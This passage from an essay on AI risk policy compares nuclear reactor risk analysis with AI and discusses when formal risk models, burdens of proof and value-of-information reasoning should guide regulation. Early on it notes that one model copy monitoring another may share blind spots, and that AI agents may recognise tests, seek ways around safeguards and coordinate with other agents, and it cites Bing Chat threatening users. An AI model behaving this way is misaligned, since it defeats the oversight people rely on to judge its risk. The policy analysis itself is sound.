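Rasmussen's team could estimate how often a cooling system would fail because engineers knew which pumps and valves it contained and had some data on how often those parts broke. An AI model has no comparable parts list. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted together in training, and nobody has failure rates for groups of them. Testers can measure how often the whole model misbehaves under particular conditions, but these measurements are more like a reactor's operating record than a fault tree, and like that record they are a poor guide to very rare events.

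Physics also helped the reactor analysts check that their list of accidents was fairly complete. A large release of radioactivity could happen only if the fuel melted, so they could work backwards from that event. But Lewis and colleagues pointed out that nobody can prove such a list complete, and they thought the study might have underrated fires and earthquakes. In AI, no single event has to come before every catastrophe, so a fault tree for stolen hospital data would be little help with an engineered disease or a gradual loss of human control.

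The Reactor Safety Study covered two types of water-cooled reactor that were already in use and would run for decades. It still warned against applying its risk figure to the reactors of 2000, because later designs would be different. AI companies replace their models much faster, sometimes before an incident study of the old model is finished.

Safeguards that share a weakness are a problem in both nuclear power and AI. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. General Electric's figure was plausible only if backup systems failed independently, and a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. An AI company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another could make the same mistake,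 since both copies are likely to have the same blind spots.

A pump also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. The closest equivalent to an AI agent in a nuclear plant was the human operator, who could misunderstand an alarm or save the plant by improvising, and nuclear analysts found operators harder to model than machinery. An AI agent that can recognise a test, look for ways around a safeguard and coordinate with other agents is even harder to model, because its failure rate during testing may differ from its failure rate in use.

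## When a formal model should be required

Nobody can yet calculate the risk from an AI agent the way Rasmussen's team did for a reactor. A law that made such a calculation a condition for restricting agents, or for releasing them, would in practice forbid whichever it applied to. The effect of requiring a model therefore depends on who has to supply it and what happens if they can't.

### What a model adds to an argument

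A good reason to want a formal model is that people can correct it, as titotal did with the AI 2027 forecast. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that numbers also let officials rank dangers by size, see at which step of an attack AI adds most to the harm, work out which missing measurement matters most, and attach a confidence level to each estimate.

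In *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, argues that assessments written only in words have two main faults: they don't let anyone compare risks consistently when money is short, and they usually overlook events that make each other worse. She gives the example of three storms that met off the coast of New England and did far more damage together than they would have done one after another. Three separate forecasts of "bad weather" would not have conveyed the extra damage from the storms meeting.

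Numbers can also reduce alarm. RAND's count of warheads and farmland made extinction by nuclear weapons alone look less plausible than many people assume. But the graph that accompanied AI 2027 probably caused alarm, and the summary of the Reactor Safety Study gave too much reassurance. In both cases outsiders had to check the work to correct the impression, so requiring a model is of little use unless critics can examine it.

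These reasons support building models where possible, but they don't justify ignoring every claim that lacks one. The US National Academies accept that for some important elements of risk "no valid method of quantification is available". If a law required numbers for those elements too, analysts would have to leave the elements out or make the numbers up.

### Reasons that citizens can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on political legitimacy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and change. The ban would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from these models. A government that asks them to make this sacrifice because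 forecasters put the risk of extinction at 3 per cent has to be able to explain that figure, which the forecasters themselves can't do.

This is a strong argument against relying on an unexplained number but a weaker one for requiring a formal model, because an official can give a good public reason without a formal model. Suppose a trial found that novices using a certain AI model could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure and novices without it could not. A start-up that objected to a ban could examine the trial and dispute it, and might find that much easier than disputing a simulation with 50 inputs, all guessed by experts.

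The principle also applies to people who would be exposed to the danger. They did not agree to it, and "the risk is negligible" is another controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote that the burden of evidence is asymmetric, because advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions on freedom. That is fair in a debate with those advocates. But a government that chooses not to restrict AI because it believes the risk is low is also relying on an estimate, and other people will suffer if the estimate is wrong.

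One reader of the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so unsure about the risk and yet so sure that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They had put off that argument to a later essay. The legitimacy argument now supports only a sliding scale, on which the government owes a better explanation to the people who lose by a measure when the burden is heavier or falls more unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

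### What follows from not knowing

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He accused Cowen of making this argument and looked for a version of it that might work.

Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. A base rate for the danger depends on the choice of reference class. No new arrival has ever destroyed humanity, which gives a rate of zero, but for AI, Alexander can point to about a dozen times in human evolution when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor. An estimate based on counting possible motives depends on how many one lists. If killing everyone is one of a hundred things the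 aliens might want, the estimate is 1 per cent, and adding another hundred harmless motives halves it.

The last version treats a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to early statements that there was "no evidence" the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander is right that the lack of a model doesn't make a risk small. His rule of assigning a 50 per cent probability under total ignorance is less reliable. Someone could be equally ignorant about whether AI will lead to extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a golden age. At most one of these can happen, so they can't all have a 50 per cent chance. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a high or low probability, so an official who has to decide must look for other evidence.

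### Who controls the evidence

AI companies hold much of that evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies can also have a legal reason not to write dangers down. The paper quotes a guide for businesses that warns that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the other side in court.

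If regulators can't act without strong evidence, and the companies they regulate decide what evidence exists, those companies partly decide when regulators can act. The evidence is also uneven because some harms are harder to measure than others. Testing whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group is fairly easy, but measuring the subtle associations it makes when it describes people is much harder. A strict standard of proof would lead officials to address the insults and neglect the associations, even if the associations did more harm.

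Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues print similar remarks made about tobacco in 1965, climate change in 1990 and an AI bill in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which.

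The guessing game doesn't show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong. People must also have asked for more evidence about many dangers that turned out to be small, but nobody collects those quotations. The tobacco companies were disputing extensive evidence about actual deaths, whereas the evidence about an AI catastrophe is thin. The point about who controls the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it is much harder to answer.

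### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues would deal with the problem by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what companies can do, such as banning a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, such as requiring a label that lists the ingredients. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt a labelling rule, because the rule will improve the evidence.

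They list 15 goals of this kind for AI. Companies would register their most advanced models with the government, report on their risks, let independent assessors examine them, document how they could shut the models down, and disclose serious incidents. The law would protect employees who report violations. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of the goals and the UK one. Some American states have since passed laws of this type. None of the seven jurisdictions let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Such comparisons would give companies a reason to take the documents seriously.

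*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, would require a high standard of evidence for risks before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. It also calls for a registry, testing and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues, who treat the article as part of the opposing camp, object that it gives regulators no particular role in these measures, that some of its milestones are too vague to tell whether they have been reached, and that it did not disclose five authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect. Several of the authors have since disclosed such ties.

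Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but the two groups largely agree on the main question. Both want governments to help gather evidence now, and both accept that costly restrictions may need more evidence. Neither position requires a formal model before a company must report that its agents broke into someone else's computers.

Process rules impose burdens too. Casper and colleagues are surely right that the harm from making the wrong company fill in a registration form is "practically negligible", but independent assessment of every advanced model demands more, because it needs specialists who are in short supply.

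### Whether safety needs the same proof as danger

The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in January 1986. NGI's *Framework for risk assessment* cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 274 years and expected to lose only one.

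Nine safe flights could not support the shuttle managers' figure. A shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of being lost on each flight would still have had a 5 per cent chance of surviving nine. The managers could have defended their figure only with a model of how the parts might fail, backed by evidence about each part. Their claim about safety was as much a numerical claim as a prediction of disaster would have been.

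Equally precise claims should therefore meet the same standard. A claim that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe needs evidence for that figure, and so does a claim that the chance is below 0.01 per cent. The second is usually harder to support because it requires ruling out every important route to catastrophe. Claims that a danger is merely possible, or that nobody has measured it, need much less evidence, but neither implies a number.

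Often neither side can meet the standard, so the outcome depends on the law's default. The office of the New Zealand prime minister's chief science adviser warns that no innovation is possible without some uncertainty, so "an absolute sense of precaution leads to stasis" (PMCSA, 2021). But permitting anything that nobody has proved dangerous by default rewards companies for not investigating the dangers.

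A sensible approach is to ask each side for the evidence it can most easily produce. The developer has the model, the test results and the records of use, so it should supply evidence about what its system can do and how well its safeguards work. A government that wants to restrict the system should show the benefits and drawbacks of the restriction. The EU's code already gives developers a version of the first task, and Cochrane's test of regulation covers the second.

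### How likely a danger has to be

The cost of a precaution determines how likely a danger has to be before the precaution is worthwhile. Suppose the danger has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution that costs *C* removes a share *e* of the risk. On average it saves *e* × *p* × *L*, so it is worth taking if

p > C / (eL)

If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a measure would remove a fifth of the risk, *eL* is $2 trillion. At a cost of $10 billion, the measure is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is above 0.5 per cent, but at $200 billion the probability has to be above 10 per cent.

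Now suppose that credible estimates of the probability run from 2 to 25 per cent. If the measure costs $10 billion, everyone whose estimate is in that range should accept it, so a better estimate within the range can't change the decision. If it costs $200 billion, people at the lower end should reject it and people at the upper end should accept it, so a better model could change the decision.

The rule requires an estimate of how likely disaster is if nobody takes the precaution. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained this with an asteroid. If people would certainly deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact is about zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. A world without precautions is hard even to describe for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to make them more useful. Two forecasters who both give a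 5 per cent chance of disaster may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

The share *e* is at least as uncertain. If the $10 billion measure removes 5 per cent of the risk instead of 20, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent, which is the bottom of the range of estimates. If the measure increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, no probability of disaster can justify it. Their disagreement with people who want such restrictions is partly about *e*, and a model that estimates only the probability of catastrophe would not resolve it.

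### What a better model is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is likely to turn out if somebody investigates first. Suppose officials think the 2 and 25 per cent estimates are equally likely to be right, which makes the average probability 13.5 per cent. The measure costs $200 billion and saves $270 billion on average, a net gain of $70 billion, so they should adopt it if they have to decide today.

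If a perfect study showed officials which estimate was right, they would reject the measure at 2 per cent and gain nothing. At 25 per cent they would adopt it and save $500 billion, for a net gain of $300 billion. The average gain with the study is $150 billion, compared with $70 billion without it, so the study is worth up to $80 billion. The same study would be worth nothing for the $10 billion measure, since officials would adopt that measure whatever they learned.

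Real studies can be wrong. If this one identifies the correct estimate 80 per cent of the time, a "high" result raises the probability of disaster to 20.4 per cent, and a "low" result cuts it to 6.6 per cent. Officials would adopt the measure only after a high result. Their average gain would be $104 billion, which makes the study worth $34 billion. If the study is right only 60 per cent of the time, a low result still leaves the probability at 11.2 per cent, above the threshold. Officials would then adopt the measure whatever the result, so the study would be worth nothing to them. In this example, a model has to be right at least 65 per cent of the time to affect the decision.

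Requiring a formal model makes sense when credible estimates of a risk fall on both sides of the threshold for action and the model could be good enough to move officials from one side to the other. Demands for a model usually leave out these conditions. Probably no current model of the chance that AI causes human extinction meets the second, because nobody can check the output. SaferAI's models of cybercrime come closer because their estimates can be checked against later attacks.

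### The cost of waiting

A study also takes time, and the harm may occur before it is finished. Suppose the $200 billion measure costs $20 billion a year for ten years, the risk is spread evenly over those years, and officials can cancel the measure at no cost. The table shows the average net gain, in billions of dollars, from the study that is right 80 per cent of the time, excluding the study's cost.

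| Policy | Study takes two years | Study takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measure and ignore the study | 70 | 70 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 83 | 62 |
| Adopt now, and reconsider after the study | 97 | 90 |

Waiting for the study is better than adopting the measure without it if the study takes two years, but worse if it takes four. Adopting the measure now and reconsidering it later is best in both cases. If officials could never cancel the measure, they would not have that option, and they should wait if the study takes two years. The case for requiring a formal model first is therefore much stronger for measures that are hard to undo, such as breaking up a company, than for a temporary limit on one use of an AI model.

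Most measures are harder to cancel than the one in the table. Agencies hire staff to administer them, and companies that can afford to comply may come to like a rule that keeps out competitors. A law can reduce this problem by setting an expiry date, or by stating in advance which findings would tighten or loosen the rule. People who disagree about what the study will find may still agree on what should happen after each result.

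Some measures also affect how much evidence officials can gather. Banning the use of a model would prevent harm from it but would also stop officials from learning how people use it. Releasing it only to vetted customers, with mandatory incident reporting, would provide some protection and some data.

### When averages are not enough

Comparing average costs and savings is an ordinary way to choose a flood barrier, but people dispute whether it works at all for human extinction. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, the loss of eight billion people comes to $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A $200 billion measure that removed a fifth of the risk would then be worth taking if the probability of extinction was above one in 80,000. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, the same arithmetic would justify spending up to about $60 trillion, roughly half of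 the world's yearly output, on that measure.

Including the value of all possible future people lowers the threshold almost to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The same arithmetic can also reverse the conclusion, because even a small chance that a measure makes extinction more likely, perhaps by handing the lead to a more reckless developer, is multiplied by the same enormous loss. The answer then depends on small probabilities on both sides, which nobody can estimate well.

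Shulman and Thornley think governments can avoid the problem by leaving out the distant future. Arguments that rest on the value of future generations imply that people today should accept extreme sacrifices, which a democratic government can't demand of its voters. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

Jones reaches a similar conclusion in his follow-up paper, finding that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. In an earlier version, he compares this with the pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP because of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. The comparison is useful for judging the scale of spending, but it doesn't make his borrowed estimates of extinction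 risk any firmer, because officials in 2020 could count actual deaths and there is no comparable record for extinction.

People also disagree about what to do with a probability they don't trust. Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, and drawing a yellow ball wins a prize. The first urn has 50 yellow balls. The second has at least 10, and if every number from 10 to 100 is equally likely, the chance of drawing yellow is 55 per cent. Most people still choose the first urn, because they know its odds.

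An official can feel the same reluctance about the estimates of 2 and 25 per cent. One who averages them will adopt the $200 billion measure, as will one who wants to be safe if the higher estimate is right. A third will reject it because they think a costly measure must be justified even to people who believe the lower estimate. All three have the same evidence, so a better model would help them only if it narrowed the range. They could also use robust decision making, which looks for plans that do tolerably well across the whole range.

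Paté-Cornell adds that averages are not enough for people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes. She thinks officials may choose to ignore a rare disaster, but should at least do so openly.

### Six levels of analysis

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels of treating uncertainty, as an alternative to a simple choice between modelling a risk and not modelling it. It also discusses when the most complex and costly level is justified. *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2002) explains what each level can support. The example here, an AI system that helps criminals attack hospitals' computers, is invented.

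Level 0 only identifies the hazard. For example, testers find that the system can write software that locks a hospital's files. Identifying the hazard is enough if the remedy is easy and obvious, such as training the system to refuse.

A Level 1 analysis describes the worst case, in which every hospital in the country loses its computers at once. This can settle a decision if even the worst case is tolerable. Abrahamsson thinks it is rarely much use, because someone can always imagine something worse, such as the same attack during an epidemic.

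Level 2 replaces the worst case with the worst that is reasonably plausible, say 50 hospitals for two weeks. Engineers often work this way, for example when they check a public building's fire safety against a severe but believable fire. Level 2 works poorly for comparing dangers, because nobody knows whether two "plausible" limits are equally cautious. Suppose one danger could plausibly kill 1,000 people but kills one a year on average, and another could plausibly kill 500 but kills 20 a year on average. A Level 2 ranking would put the first danger above the second, although the second kills 20 times as many people on average.

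Level 3 gives a best estimate, such as two hospitals attacked a year. Analysts can use this estimate to compare costs and benefits, but it doesn't show how far off it might be.

Level 4 gives a whole distribution. Analysts often draw it as a risk curve, which shows the probability that losses exceed each possible amount within a given time (National Academies, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, 2023). The curve might show a 60 per cent chance of at least one attack this year and a 10.5 per cent chance of at least ten. SaferAI's distributions of yearly losses are an example of Level 4.

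Level 5 separates chance from ignorance by drawing a family of curves. The 10.5 per cent might be the average of two accounts of how criminals behave, one giving a 1 per cent chance of ten attacks and the other 20 per cent. Research could show which account is right. If both accounts gave 10.5 per cent, the remaining uncertainty would be due to chance, and the hospitals would do better to spend the money on backups than on research.

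An analyst needs only the level that the decision requires. In the earlier example, a defensible lower estimate of 2 per cent is enough for the $10 billion measure. For the $200 billion measure, officials need to know how much research could narrow the range, which calls for something like level 5. A family of curves still covers only the accounts that somebody thought of, and Abrahamsson counts incompleteness among the uncertainties that are hardest to quantify. A survey of experts who give different numbers amounts to level 5 only if each number comes from a worked-out account of what would happen.

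### The least evidence for each kind of claim

A ranking can be sound even when the absolute numbers are poor. If an analyst uses the same method to assess two routes for a new road, much of the error will affect both and won't change their ranking. Abrahamsson warns that this stops being true when the alternatives are less alike, as when dangerous goods could go by road or by rail. Ranking two safeguards against the same kind of cyberattack is like ranking the two routes, but ranking cyberattacks against a gradual loss of human control is harder than comparing road with rail.

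Showing that a risk is below a legal limit is more demanding, because the absolute number matters. Abrahamsson looked at about twenty Swedish risk analyses and found that their methods and assumptions differed widely. He thought that comparing such results with a fixed limit was fairly arbitrary without a proper account of the uncertainties. Touzet and colleagues suggest that AI regulators could compare the estimates from developers' risk models with limits set in advance. The regulators would first have to prescribe a common method, because otherwise a developer could choose assumptions that put its estimate below the limit.

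Regulators would also have to say how sure a developer must be that its system's risk is below the limit. Suppose the limit is a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster a year, and two equally credible models give 0.01 and 0.17 per cent. The average is 0.09 per cent, so the system passes, although there is an even chance that its true risk is above the limit. A rule that required 95 per cent confidence would reject the system.

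The table gives the minimum evidence required for each kind of claim. Expert judgement alone supports only the claim that certain experts hold a certain view.

| Claim | Least evidence that can support it | Lowest level of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is possible | A coherent scenario in which no step contradicts known facts, or one past case | 0 |
| There is a plausible mechanism | A step-by-step causal account, with tests or precedents for the steps most in doubt | 0, with evidence for each step |
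| One risk is larger than another | Best estimates made by the same method for comparable risks, in an order that survives reasonable changes to the assumptions | 3 |
| The probability is about a given number | Frequencies from comparable cases, or a quantitative risk model whose inputs and structure outsiders can check, with a range | 4 |
| The risk is below a legal limit | A quantitative risk model built by a prescribed method, checked independently, and showing with the required confidence that the risk is below the limit | 4, or 5 if the law sets a confidence level |
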